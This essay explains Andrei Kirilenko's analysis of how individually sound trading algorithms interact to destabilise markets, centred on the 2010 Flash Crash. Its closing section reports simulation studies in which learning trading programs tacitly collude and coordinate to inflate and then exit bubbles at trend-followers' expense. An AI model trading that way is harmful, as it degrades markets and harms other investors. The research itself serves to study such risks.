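# Andrei Kirilenko on systemic risk from interacting trading algorithms and AI

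## Kirilenko's work and how an automated market operates

Andrei Kirilenko is a Ukrainian-born economist and Professor of Finance at the University of Cambridge who studies markets in which computer programs do most of the trading. He is best known for his analysis of the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share and futures prices collapsed and recovered in about half an hour. After a doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania, he spent 12 years at the International Monetary Fund working on financial crises, according to Cambridge Judge Business School. In 2008 he joined the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US agency that regulates futures markets, to develop tools for monitoring automated trading. He became its chief economist in December 2010, some months after the crash, and held the post until December 2012, according to a biography on The Conversation. He moved to MIT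 in 2013, to Imperial College London in 2015 and to Cambridge in 2019, where he founded the Centre for Finance, Technology and Regulation.

Kirilenko argues that trading programs can each do their job well and still interact in ways that make the whole market more likely to break down. Regulators therefore have to supervise the entire system, and they need machines to do it because people cannot keep up with the speed of the programs' trading.

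Kirilenko states this most fully in *Moore's Law versus Murphy's Law* (2013), an article he wrote with Andrew Lo, a financial economist at MIT. They write that "optimal" decisions by individual algorithms or firms may interact in ways that make the financial system more prone to disruption. They favour removing errors from each program but don't think that would be enough. They support the claim with a review of incidents between 2007 and 2012, but don't estimate how often such harmful interactions occur.

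### A small order book

How a program could do its job and still add to a crash is easiest to see in the order book, the exchange's live list of offers to buy and sell, by price and quantity. Take a stock with the prices that Kirilenko and Lo use in one of their own examples, a best bid of $100.01 and a best offer of $100.02, and suppose these quantities:

| Price | Shares buyers bid for | Shares sellers offer |
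|---|---|---|
| $100.04 | | 600 |
| $100.03 | | 500 |
| $100.02 | | 300 |
| $100.01 | 200 | |
| $100.00 | 400 | |
| $99.99 | 500 | |
| $99.98 | 700 | |

The best bid is the highest price at which anyone has promised to buy, and the best offer is the lowest at which anyone has promised to sell. The one-cent gap between them is the bid–offer spread.

Now a pension fund sells 1,000 shares at once. The exchange's computer matches the order against the highest bids first: 200 shares at $100.01, then 400 at $100.00, then 400 of the 500 at $99.99. The fund receives an average of $99.998 a share, or $12 less in total than if every share had sold at $100.01. The best bid is now $99.99, for the remaining 100 shares, and the spread has widened from one cent to three. The price fell because the order was larger than the quantity waiting near the top of the book, not because anyone learned something new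 about the company. The market had enough liquidity (the capacity to absorb a quick trade without a large move in price) for 200 shares but not for 1,000.

The fund could instead have posted its own offer at $100.02 and waited for buyers, at the risk that none would come or that the price would fall in the meantime. It paid $12 for immediacy, the ability to trade without waiting for a counterparty. A large investor usually hands such a sale to an execution program, which splits the "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and spreads them over time. This tends to be cheaper, provided the program does not sell faster than new buyers arrive.

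Suppose the fund's sale filled a market maker's bid for 400 shares at $100.00. A market maker is a trader who continuously offers both to buy and to sell, and holds a small inventory between trades. Market makers exist because buyers and sellers do not arrive at the same moment. This one can earn $4 by selling the 400 shares to the next buyer at $100.01, but until that buyer appears, it carries the risk that the price keeps falling. If it sells straight into the book instead of waiting, it gets $99.99 for 100 shares and $99.98 for the other 300. It loses $7 and pushes the best bid down by another cent.

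So the market maker has managed its risk sensibly, but its selling has added to the fall that prompted it to sell. If the traders who bought those 400 shares are also market makers with little room for inventory, they soon face the same choice. The economic theory behind this predates algorithms. As Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain it in *'Flash Crash'* (2017), intermediaries can smooth a small imbalance between buyers and sellers, but their capacity to bear risk is limited. When selling pressure exceeds that capacity, prices can swing wildly without any important news.

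On some exchanges, a firm can register as a designated market maker. It must then meet capital requirements and quote both buy and sell prices throughout trading hours, in return for lower fees. The E-mini, the S&P 500 stock index futures contract in which the Flash Crash began, has no designated market makers. Firms make markets in it because doing so is profitable, and they have no obligation to continue when it isn't.

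### Speed

High-frequency traders (HFTs), firms whose programs trade very often and very fast and hold positions only briefly, have taken over much of this intermediation. Kirilenko and Lo cite a 2012 estimate that HFTs accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of trading across shares, derivatives and the major currencies, though reportedly few firms were involved. Their balance sheets are also small: Charles Himmelberg of Goldman Sachs thought in 2019 that the whole sector probably had less capital than a single major bank, according to a Financial Times article that BusinessDay republished.

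Kirilenko and his co-authors reject the description of HFTs as ordinary market makers with faster computers. In their data, HFTs tended to buy just before prices rose and sell just before they fell, which a trader who simply stands ready to deal with anyone would not do.

In the example, only 100 shares remain on the bid at $99.99 after the fund's sale. A fast program can infer from the order book that this level is about to disappear. It sells those 100 shares to whoever is still bidding for them, then posts its own quotes one step lower, a bid at $99.98 and an offer at $99.99. The fast firm makes a small profit, and the slower trader who had bid $99.99 has bought just before the price fell. Kirilenko and his colleagues call this immediacy absorption. In his *Testimony of Andrei Kirilenko* (2014) to the US Senate's agriculture committee, he argued that even a small cost of this kind leads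 traditional market makers to cut their inventories, possibly to levels too low to cushion a large sale.

Whether a trader escapes such a loss depends on latency, the delay between an event and its being recorded or received. Suppose the trader bidding for 700 shares at $99.98 sees the price falling and decides to cancel. News of the fund's sale must first travel from the exchange to the trader, a delay Kirilenko calls market feed latency. The cancellation must then travel back to the exchange (communication latency) and pass through the exchange's systems (trading system latency). If another sell order gets through first, the trader buys 700 shares it no longer wants. Firms pay for faster data feeds and for server space beside the exchange's matching engine, but they can usually do nothing about the delay inside the exchange.

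That last delay also varies widely. Kirilenko told the senators that an exchange advertising an average of 3 milliseconds may take 100 microseconds to handle one message and 25 milliseconds to handle another, 250 times as long. From these preliminary results, he hypothesized that established HFTs, which by some estimates took part in half of all trading, see so many of their own messages go through that they can predict the delay better than anyone else, and that a newcomer would have to lose money for a long time to learn as much. If he is right, a few firms could continue to dominate a market that is open to everyone.

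HFTs are the fastest of several kinds of automated trader. By Kirilenko's account, programs that trade on economic fundamentals may plan over days, arbitrage programs (which exploit price differences between related assets) over minutes or hours, market makers over seconds and HFTs over microseconds. He regards this mixture as a strength on a normal day. Under stress, the slow programs can't respond as quickly as the fast ones move the price.

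### From the pit to the server farm

Kirilenko often explains how markets have changed by describing the trading pit, the floor of a futures exchange where people shouted and signalled their orders face to face. A trained eye could see structure in what looked to a visitor like chaos. Market makers stood at certain posts, floor brokers gathered round them to get good prices for customers, and other traders wandered the floor looking for opportunities. They wore jackets of certain colours, used common gestures and had designated functions. Server farms have replaced the floor, message protocols have replaced the gestures, and anonymous algorithms have replaced the people. He told the Senate committee that these algorithms often run with little or no human oversight.

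Supervision in the trading pit relied on what people could see and hear. An official could watch a known trader in a known place, and an overheard conversation could start an investigation. Algorithms, as Kirilenko put it, "don't brag on the phone". Most of the high-frequency traders that he and his colleagues identified in two years of E-mini data had not registered with the federal regulators. In a February 2013 lecture at the University of Massachusetts, reported by its Isenberg School of Management, he complained that regulators still worked from a 1980s view of people in multi-coloured jackets, when they faced a "complex adaptive system of computer algorithms".

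Kirilenko concludes that anyone who wants to know what is going on in an automated market needs to understand technology and data processing as well as finance and regulation. Regulators have to look for persistent patterns in data, where they once looked at faces. Kirilenko and Lo add that risk controls that depend on experienced human judgement operate at human speed, and that the success of algorithmic trading has "pushed" humans "to the periphery" of the market. A supervisor watching for trouble by eye will usually spot it after the trades are done.

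The contrast probably makes the pit look a little more transparent than it was. A coloured jacket showed who a trader was and what the trader was supposed to be doing, but not what the trader intended, and shouted orders did not leave the record that electronic messages do. Kirilenko's team used transaction-level data that the CFTC held as regulator to sort accounts into HFTs, market makers and other groups by how they actually traded. An observer on the floor could hardly have done that second by second for a whole market. Automation has made markets invisible to the unaided eye, but it has also made them easier to inspect for an agency with the data and the skills, which is a stronger argument for machine supervision than the comparison with coloured jackets.

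### What he has said, and when

Most of what Kirilenko has said on the subject dates from a few years after the crash. His article with Lo also proposes a set of design principles called "Financial Regulation 2.0". He wrote the study of the Flash Crash published in the Journal of Finance in 2017 with Albert Kyle, Mehrdad Samadi and Tugkan Tuzun. The Senate testimony of May 2014 is his own, though it draws on joint research. The Massachusetts lecture is known from the university's summary. Newspapers and magazines add some short quotations, but they differ on his part in the official inquiry. The Financial Times says he wrote the regulator's report, while The New Yorker's *Rise of the Trader-Bots* (2015) calls him a lead author. The Isenberg account says only that the joint report of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission drew in part on his team's analysis.

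Kirilenko does not oppose automation, and he told The New Yorker that it should in principle make markets "cheaper, faster, and more accessible". It is less clear how much harm he expects from its failures. According to the Isenberg School of Management's summary of the 2013 lecture, he said that events like the Flash Crash shake some participants' confidence for a while but probably have little effect on markets' ability to allocate resources and risks. A year later he told the Senate committee that such events raise questions about how automated futures markets ought to be organised. In the January 2019 Financial Times article, he warned against letting markets become so "technologically complex and inter-connected that it's dangerous to the financial system". These statements are compatible, since the first concerns crashes that had already happened and the last a danger still to be avoided.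 But his 2013 remarks do not support citing him for the view that trading algorithms threaten the whole economy.

A search found no public statement by Kirilenko on automated markets after that 2019 interview. He does not appear to have said anything since about machine learning in trading or about AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a task over many steps without a person directing each one. The newest journal article that Cambridge Judge Business School lists for him, from 2020, is about selecting crypto assets, and most of the press coverage listed since 2022 is about the war in Ukraine, where his home city is Mariupol. He co-authored a 2015 paper on identifying trading strategies with Gaussian processes, a machine learning method, but it used the method to study the market. GRC World Forums interviewed the programme lead for AI governance in finance at the Cambridge centre he founded,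 but that person's opinions are not evidence of Kirilenko's. His argument concerns trading algorithms as he found them between about 2008 and 2019, and applying it to AI agents is an inference that other people have to defend.

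## What his team found about the Flash Crash

Kirilenko's evidence on trading algorithms comes mainly from one afternoon. On 6 May 2010, the market was already volatile and losing liquidity when, at 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The press later identified the company as Waddell & Reed. In a joint report that September, the staffs of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) named this sale as the trigger of the Flash Crash.

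Kirilenko's team later produced two versions of the preliminary study on which the staffs drew in part. In *The Flash Crash*, a working paper that they revised until May 2014, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) argued that fast traders made the crash worse. In their 2017 Journal of Finance article of the same name, they kept most of the measurements but no longer said that fast traders had made the crash worse.

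### Thirty-six minutes

The fund's program was set to sell at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale would last. After a minute in which the market traded 20,000 contracts, its target would be 1,800, rising to 5,400 if the market traded 60,000. This rule works well when heavy trading means there are many buyers, but badly when traders are mostly passing the same contracts to one another.

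At first there were enough buyers. HFTs, other intermediaries, long-term investors and arbitrageurs all bought the E-mini contracts. The arbitrageurs simultaneously sold S&P 500 shares or SPY, an exchange-traded fund that tracks the index, which spread the selling from Chicago's futures market to the stock market.

HFTs as a group bought about 3,000 contracts in the first ten minutes. Some then began selling aggressively into the remaining bids, often to other HFTs that were no more willing to hold the contracts. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, HFTs traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of the total, while their combined holdings changed by only about 200. Kirilenko and his colleagues call this a "hot potato" effect.

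By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes. The order book held bids for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day, and the fund's program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and over the next 23 minutes the E-mini rose 6.4 per cent. The whole episode therefore lasted 36 minutes, according to the working paper.

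Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of 2:40. Many of the orders came from private investors, and some were stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) report in *The Flash Crash* that shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, then returned to $39.51 by 2:50.

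### What the traders held

Kirilenko's team used the CFTC's records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before to find out how intermediaries had behaved. Each record shows the accounts on both sides, the time to the second, and which side was aggressive, meaning its order executed against one already waiting in the order book. The team sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded.

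The team classed an account as an intermediary if it met three conditions on 3 to 5 May. It had to trade at least 10 contracts on one of those days. Its end-of-day net position could average no more than 5 per cent of its trading volume, and its holdings during the day could typically differ from that final position by no more than 0.5 per cent of volume. The team labelled the 16 most frequent traders among these intermediaries HFTs and the rest market makers. Each account kept its label on 6 May whatever it did that day, so reclassification could not hide a change in behaviour.

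| Type of trader | How the authors identified it | Accounts on 6 May | Share of volume, 3–5 May | Share of volume, 6 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HFTs | The 16 most active intermediaries | 16 | 34.2% | 28.6% |
| Market makers | All other intermediaries | 179 | 10.5% | 9.0% |
| Fundamental buyers | Net purchases of at least 15% of own volume | 1,263 | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| Fundamental sellers | Net sales of at least 15% of own volume | 1,276 | 12.1% | 10.0% |
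| Opportunistic traders | Everyone else, including arbitrageurs | 5,808 | 30.8% | 40.1% |
| Small traders | Fewer than 10 contracts in the day | 6,880 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The HFTs together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. The two groups' combined holdings never exceeded 6,000, which is 8 per cent of the 75,000 contracts the fund set out to sell. During the fall, fundamental sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than fundamental buyers bought. That was far more than the HFTs and market makers had room for, and opportunistic traders took most of it.

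The authors then tested whether the intermediaries had traded differently on the day. For each group they estimated this equation, second by second:

Δy(t) = α + φ·Δy(t−1) + δ·y(t−1) + Σ β(i)·Δp(t−i) + ε(t), with i running from 0 to 20

Here y is the number of contracts the group holds, p is the price in ticks and Δ is the change from the previous second. A tick, the smallest possible price move, is a quarter of an index point, or $12.50 a contract. The coefficient δ measures how quickly the group sheds its holdings. β(0) is the number of extra contracts it buys in a second when the price rises by one tick, and the other βs measure its response to price changes up to 20 seconds earlier.

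On the three earlier days, β(0) was about 32 for HFTs and about −14 for market makers, which means that HFTs bought as the price rose and sold as it fell, while market makers did the opposite. Kirilenko and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the HFTs' overall pattern during the 13 minutes of falling prices on 6 May, but the market makers' pattern did change. Market makers normally bought about 15 contracts in the second in which the price dropped a tick. During the crash they bought about one, and a second later they were selling.

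That is weaker evidence than it may sound that HFTs behaved as usual. The estimated change in their β(0) was only about one contract, but the margin of error was roughly 14 in either direction, so the test could have missed a fairly large shift. The equation also explains only about 2 per cent of the variation in their second-by-second trading. Even if HFTs behaved as usual, they could still do harm. Shortly before the pause, they aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts, and prices dropped further. Market makers as a group kept the contracts they had bought until trading resumed.

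### Immediacy absorption

In the working paper, Kirilenko's team argues that immediacy absorption, an everyday practice of HFTs, could make a crash worse. Suppose an index future pays $50 a point and bids for only 100 contracts remain at 1,000.00. HFTs sell 100 contracts to those bidders, then immediately bid for 100 at 999.75 and offer 100 at 1,000.00. Because they arrive before anyone else, they are first in the queue at both prices.

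If the selling continues, they buy 100 contracts back at 999.75 and make a quarter of a point on each, or $1,250 in all. They are at the front of the queue, so if the selling stops and buyers appear, they can resell contracts within milliseconds at the price they paid.

The trading records fit this description. On 3 to 5 May, HFTs did 34 per cent of all aggressive buying, but 58 per cent of it in the last 100 contracts before a price rise and 15 per cent in the first 100 contracts at the new price. Market makers' share rose only from 7 to 9 per cent before a price rise, and they were more often than usual the ones selling too cheaply. Over the whole of 6 May, the day of the crash, however, the HFTs' share of those last 100 contracts was only 39 per cent, while that of opportunistic traders rose from 19 to 34 per cent, so firms outside the group of 16 did a good deal of this trading.

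An example shows why such small losses lead market makers to cut their inventories. Suppose a market maker buys ten lots of 100 contracts, earning $1,250 on each lot it can resell a tick higher and losing $1,250 on each lot it buys just before the price drops. It earns $7,500 if two lots lose money but only $2,500 if four do, for the same risk, so it would sensibly quote for fewer contracts. If a large sale then exhausts the market makers' reduced capacity, they will buy more only at much lower prices. As the price falls, the bids at each price run out sooner, HFTs act even faster, and the most cautious market makers leave.

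Kirilenko and colleagues take the link between costs and small inventories from a theoretical model by Jennifer Huang and Jiang Wang. They could not measure how much immediacy absorption costs market makers, because the CFTC cut off academic access to the data after their first results came out. They think other researchers will probably never be able to check their findings. In the 2017 article they describe the same trading as "stale quote sniping" and do not repeat the argument that it leaves market makers with too little inventory.

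### What "did not cause" means

The authors wrote in the working paper that HFTs "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". By "cause" they mean trigger. They looked for a change in the HFTs' behaviour that could have set off the fall, found none, and attributed the fall to the imbalance that the fund's program created. By "contributed" they mean that the HFTs' usual trading sped up a fall already under way, and that the HFTs sold their own contracts when few bids were left.

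Kirilenko's team did not test whether the crash would have happened without HFTs, and their theory suggests it might not have. If immediacy absorption keeps market makers' inventories small all year round, HFTs had helped to make the market fragile long before 2:32 p.m. Comparing 6 May with the three days before can't detect this, because HFTs were trading on all four days. Aldrich and his colleagues reach a similar view using a simulated market, in which the chance of a flash crash depends on the ratio of fast traders consuming liquidity to slower, fundamental traders.

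### Whether the sale was large enough

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, replied to the joint report the day after it came out. It pointed out that the fund's 75,000 contracts made up 1.3 per cent of that day's E-mini volume and less than 9 per cent of the volume while the program was running. It described the sale as a genuine hedge against global economic events and worsening market conditions. Terrence Duffy, CME's chairman, has also blamed world events for the fall.

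CME had an interest in defending its market, but the objection about size is serious, and the best numbers for it come from *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, by Kirilenko's co-author Kyle and Obizhaeva (2012). They estimate how far a sale of a given size should move a market. They argue that a day's trading in a very active market is equivalent to many days' trading in a single share, so selling the same fraction of daily volume moves the price further than it would for a single share. Even so, their model predicts that the fund's sale would lower the price by 0.61 per cent, and the actual fall was 5.12 per cent. Sales this large should occur several times a year, and they usually pass without a crash. Kyle and Obizhaeva suspect that the price fell further than predicted because the fund sold so fast.

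According to the working paper, fundamental sellers as a group sold about 83,600 contracts net while prices were falling. The fund's program had sold only about 35,000 by then, so more than half of this selling came from other investors, who may well have been selling because of bad news.

News could explain the E-mini's loss of about 3 per cent over the whole day, but it is a poor explanation for the crash itself, because the price returned almost to its starting point within 23 minutes. Aldrich and colleagues also compare 6 May with 9 August 2011, another day of severe stress, when CME handled a record number of messages. The E-mini followed a similar path over the same hour of that afternoon, but without the sudden plunge and rebound. They judge that unsettled conditions, combined with the size and manner of the fund's sale, are enough to account for the crash, as the CFTC and SEC staffs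 had concluded.

Eric Hunsader, chief executive of the data firm Nanex, told Euromoney that the fund's program was a red herring. Nanex argues that the program only posted offers and waited for buyers. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who obtained the fund's own trading data, found that half its orders were market orders, which execute at once at the best available price. Kirilenko and colleagues cite this finding against Nanex.

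### Sarao's orders

In 2015 the US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader working from a house near Heathrow airport, of helping to cause the crash by spoofing. A spoofer posts orders without meaning to trade, so that other people see supply or demand that isn't there. According to the criminal complaint, Sarao's program typically offered to sell 600 contracts at each of four prices some way above the best offer. The government's experts argued that such imbalances between buy and sell orders significantly affect later prices.

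Kirilenko's team could not have tested this, because their records covered only completed trades and a successful spoofer's orders never trade. Aldrich and colleagues bought the exchange's order book data, which let them test it. Over 34 sample days, they found that 2,400 extra contracts at those levels were associated with a price fall of at most 0.0135 basis points in the next five seconds. In the crash, the E-mini fell by about 500 basis points, or 5 per cent. Offers deep in the book were unusually heavy in the half hour before the crash, but they had been similarly heavy on several days in late April and early May when no crash followed.

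The authors conclude that Sarao's orders are highly unlikely to have caused the crash, and Fortune (2016), reporting on the study, said he "probably didn't, and couldn't". However, some algorithms may have been watching the deeper levels of the order book and may have driven other traders out. The study's average over 34 mostly ordinary days can't rule this out for an afternoon when buyers were already scarce.

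### The broken link between futures and shares

Menkveld and Yueshen draw attention to the arbitrageurs. They estimate, as Aldrich and colleagues report, that the normal relation between E-mini and SPY prices broke down at about 2:44:27, a minute before the pause, and returned only at about 2:53:33. Until the pause, orders for SPY on the Nasdaq exchange kept responding to price changes in Chicago within 7 or 8 milliseconds, so the markets had not lost contact.

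Aldrich and his colleagues suspect that arbitrageurs ran into their risk limits. The arbitrageurs had been buying E-minis and selling SPY for several minutes, and the price kept moving one way, so they had no chance to unwind their positions. This matters for the dispute over HFTs because arbitrageurs had been absorbing much of the selling that intermediaries could not hold. If they stopped, that selling pressure stayed in the E-mini. The HFTs' burst of trading with one another came 46 seconds after the link broke, so the arbitrageurs' withdrawal may have done more than anything the HFTs did to turn a steep fall into a collapse. The order of events suggests this but doesn't prove it.

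Kirilenko and colleagues accept that the link may have broken. They treat this work as explaining how the crash spread across markets, whereas they studied the intermediaries in the market where it began.

### The pause and the damage

CME's Stop Logic safeguard checks whether a chain of stop orders would carry the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was six index points either way. If so, the exchange's computer stops matching orders. For five seconds on 6 May, traders could submit, change and cancel orders but not trade. An auction then set a single price at which the market reopened. The pause gave slower traders time to post bids, and nobody could gain by being first. Kirilenko and colleagues credit it with interrupting the fall, and Kirilenko later based his case for more such pauses on this episode.

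Aldrich and colleagues are less sure. After the pause, SPY orders on Nasdaq stopped responding to Chicago's prices for about eight minutes, and prices in the two markets differed for roughly three minutes, at times by five index points or more. They also noticed that reports of SPY trades had been reaching the public data feed later and later since the start of the crash. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labelled as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. They suggest that traders may have come back because they could trust the data again, but they call this idea preliminary and tenuous, and allow that the pause may have been needed before the feed could correct itself. The pause and the labelling happened at almost the same time, so we can't tell from the recovery alone which mattered more.

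In the working paper, Kirilenko and his co-authors take the view that such crashes probably do little harm to how markets allocate resources. The quick recovery supports this, since few companies or investors make long-term decisions based on a price that lasts ten minutes. The losses fell on particular people, such as private investors whose stop-loss orders sold near the bottom, although exchanges cancelled some of the trades. After a similar jolt in the market for US government bonds in October 2014, Kirilenko and his co-authors wrote in the 2017 article that such events might be part of a "new normal".

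## Why sound algorithms can make an unstable market, and whether AI changes this

Crashes would be easier to prevent if each one came from a faulty program that somebody could repair. The argument by Kirilenko and Lo that repairing individual programs is not enough comes down to three premises:

1. **Complexity.** The software and hardware of financial markets have become so complex that nobody can foresee every way in which the parts may interact.
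2. **Competition.** Each firm designs its programs for its own profit, and the market rewards the fastest firms, even those that skimp on safeguards.
3. **Speed.** Markets are so closely linked that a shock can spread before people have time to step in.

### Faulty programs and harmful combinations

A component failure happens when one program or firm malfunctions. In an interaction failure, each program does its job, but harm comes from how the programs affect one another. Only interaction failures support the argument that sound algorithms can make a market unstable, because better testing could in principle prevent component failures. Kirilenko and Lo don't separate their cases this way, and their cases include both kinds.

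The broker-dealer Knight Capital suffered a plain component failure on 1 August 2012. The night before, it had installed new software to take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. A bug sent a flood of unintended orders, and within half an hour the prices of almost 150 stocks had swung sharply. Knight could not cancel most of the trades. It lost $457.6 million selling off what it had bought, which effectively wiped out its capital, and a rival acquired it that December.

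Kirilenko and Lo think more than a bug was involved. Knight and the exchange were competing for the same orders, and regulators approved the programme only four weeks before it began. Haste is therefore a plausible cause, but they don't show that the deadline led to the error.

The launch of Facebook's shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 18 May 2012 is harder to classify. Nasdaq's software calculated a single opening price from the waiting orders, normally in under 40 microseconds. Traders could change or cancel their orders until the exchange published that price, and any change made the software recalculate it. Demand that day was so heavy that a calculation took up to 5 milliseconds.

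Suppose, for illustration, that changes arrived at random at a rate of 3,000 a second. A calculation lasting 40 microseconds would finish without interruption by a change 89 per cent of the time, but one lasting 5 milliseconds would do so only about once in 3 million attempts. Nasdaq's software kept repeating its calculation until staff intervened, and trading opened half an hour late. By some estimates, traders lost $100 million.

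The traders had behaved sensibly and the software had followed its rules, so the failure came from their interaction. Hundreds of hours of testing had missed it. But Nasdaq could have avoided it by refusing changes once the calculation had begun, so the case is better evidence that interaction failures surprise people than that repairs can't prevent them.

### The loop of August 2007

The losses of quantitative hedge funds between 6 and 9 August 2007 are stronger evidence. These funds used computer models to buy some shares and bet against others, so that they could profit whether the market rose or fell. That week, some of the most successful funds suffered record losses, and one Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30 per cent of its value.

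Lo and Amir Khandani proposed that one or more funds had to sell quickly to raise cash or reduce debt. The sale would have lowered the prices of shares that similar funds also held, so those funds would have lost money and had to sell in turn. They called this explanation the Unwind Hypothesis.

Suppose that several funds own the same shares. Each has $100 million of capital from investors and has borrowed another $300 million, so it holds shares worth $400 million. Its risk rule limits its holdings to four times its capital. Suppose also that every $100 million of selling lowers the price by 1 per cent.

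Another investor now needs cash and sells $200 million of these shares, and the price falls by 2 per cent. Each fund now holds shares worth $392 million but still owes $300 million, which leaves it with $92 million of capital. Its limit is four times that, or $368 million, so it must sell $24 million of shares. All the funds do this at once, the price falls again, and they all have to repeat the calculation.

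| | Sales, five funds | Price fall, five funds | Sales, ten funds | Price fall, ten funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside investor's sale | $200m | 2.0% | $200m | 2.0% |
| Funds' first round | $120m | 1.2% | $240m | 2.4% |
| Funds' second round | $66m | 0.7% | $265m | 2.6% |
| Funds' third round | $35m | 0.3% | $264m | 2.6% |
| Total fall when selling ends | | 4.5% | | 16% |
| Capital lost by each fund | | 17% | | 52% |

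If five funds own the same shares, the selling soon fades, but if ten do, the second round of selling is larger than the first, even though the risk rule and the original sale are the same. No fund can tell from its own books how many others own the shares.

Knowing about the loop wouldn't have stopped it either, because a manager who understood it would have sold sooner to get a better price. In the five-fund example, one fund's first sale of $24 million costs the other four a total of about $3.5 million, which its risk rule doesn't account for. Real funds of this kind also had to buy back the shares they had bet against, which pushed those prices up and added to the losses.

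The evidence for the loop is indirect, because the funds would not discuss their losses publicly. Khandani and Lo first simulated a typical strategy, then examined transactions from July to September 2007. Their findings fit the explanation well. The selling had probably begun in July and centred on shares with traits that many of these funds used to choose what to buy, such as a high or low book value relative to the share price.

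### How well the premises hold up

Nobody can foresee every interaction in a large market, with or without computers, so the complexity premise is true but proves little by itself. The important question is whether people can foresee the dangerous interactions. Nasdaq's engineers did not foresee theirs. The quantitative funds had less excuse, because a similar loop of forced selling had hit Long-Term Capital Management and other bond arbitrage funds in August 1998. They could have understood the danger, but they couldn't see one another's holdings.

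Speed matters less than Kirilenko and Lo suggest. The 2007 losses built up over four days, and Nasdaq's staff ended the Facebook loop by hand. Of the interaction failures the two describe, only the Flash Crash clearly moved too fast for people to manage. Borrowing and similar portfolios can make a market unstable even at human speed, though fast programs leave less time to find other buyers.

Kirilenko, Matthew Baron and Jonathan Brogaard studied competition among high-frequency traders (HFTs) over two years of E-mini trading. As Kirilenko told the Senate committee, a handful of HFTs earned a disproportionate share of the profits, and this concentration did not decline over the two years. HFTs that specialised in taking other traders' quotes earned substantially more than those that specialised in posting quotes. New firms earned less than established ones and were more likely to leave.

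Kirilenko considers this consistent with a winner-takes-all industry. The first trader to respond to an opportunity takes the whole profit, even if the next is only nanoseconds behind. A tiny gain in speed can therefore be worth a great deal to one firm while doing almost nothing for investors, and firms end up in an arms race for speed.

This is good evidence that firms have a strong incentive to be fast. Kirilenko and Lo go further and suggest that some firms may drop risk controls that slow their orders, but they give no example of a firm that deliberately did so. What happened to Knight gives other firms a reason to keep such controls. But fear of ruin is an incomplete safeguard, because a firm's owners can lose only what they have invested, while the damage to everyone else may be larger.

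Kirilenko and Lo agree with defenders of automated trading that the same competition has made trading cheaper. They cite a study by Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld of the New York Stock Exchange, which began to publish quotes automatically in 2003 and so gave algorithms faster information about the order book. The study found that bid–offer spreads narrowed and quoted prices became more informative after the change. Kirilenko and Lo call the benefits of automation "indisputable", but add that the gains from faster trading went disproportionately to those who could best afford the technology.

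This is all consistent with their premises, because a market can be cheaper to trade in on almost every day and more fragile on the few others. But it does affect how much instability is worth tolerating. The spread mainly measures the cost of small trades, so it is a poor guide to what will happen when a very large seller arrives.

### Algorithms that learn

Since Kirilenko and Lo wrote, other economists have begun to study how learning agents interact, mostly in simulated markets. Learning agents are programs that form their strategies from data or experience instead of following hand-written rules.

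Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper published by the European Central Bank (ECB), explains a common method called Q-learning. The program keeps a table that estimates how much each action will earn in each market situation. After every trade it updates the relevant entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × latest result

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of new experience. If the table puts the value of buying in a calm market at $10 and this time the result is $20, an α of 0.1 raises the estimate to $11. In the full method, the result includes both the immediate profit and the estimated value of the situation the trade leads to. The program usually picks the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another, and it experiments less as it learns.

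Dou, Goldstein and Ji, in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which such programs traded as speculators with private information about an asset's value. If every speculator trades heavily on its information, the price soon reflects that information and they all earn little. They would all earn more by trading less heavily, but each could then gain by trading more than the others. The programs learned to limit their trading anyway, although they could not communicate and had not been instructed to cooperate.

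The programs learned to hold back from heavy trading in two ways. When there was little random trading, a large price move was a sign that a program had stopped holding back. The programs responded by trading aggressively, which made it unprofitable to stop. When there was a lot of random trading, they held back by mistake. A program that traded heavily and lost through bad luck would rate that action lower and stop trying it, so it never discovered that it was usually profitable. Goldstein calls these mechanisms "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". Both made the simulated market less liquid and its prices less informative.

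Collusion of this kind makes a market worse but doesn't crash it. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, a follow-up by the same economists, comes closer to a crash. Dou (2026) describes programs that can now plan by anticipating how today's trades will affect tomorrow's market. The simulation also includes investors who buy when prices have been rising, and arbitrageurs with limited ability to correct prices.

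When trend-following was strong, the programs learned to buy together, draw in the trend-followers and then sell to them at inflated prices. Goldstein calls the outcome a "crash-like reversal" in his slides, which the ECB also published. Such a scheme is hard to sustain because, once the bubble is large, each speculator has an incentive to sell before the others. The programs nevertheless found trading rules that kept them acting together.

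These results raise a difficulty that Kirilenko and Lo didn't face. An engineer can check a hand-written program against its specification, but a learning agent's only goal is to make money, and it meets that goal if it helps inflate a bubble and sells in time. Goldstein argues that studying each algorithm by itself can't be enough, because each learns from a market made up partly of the others.

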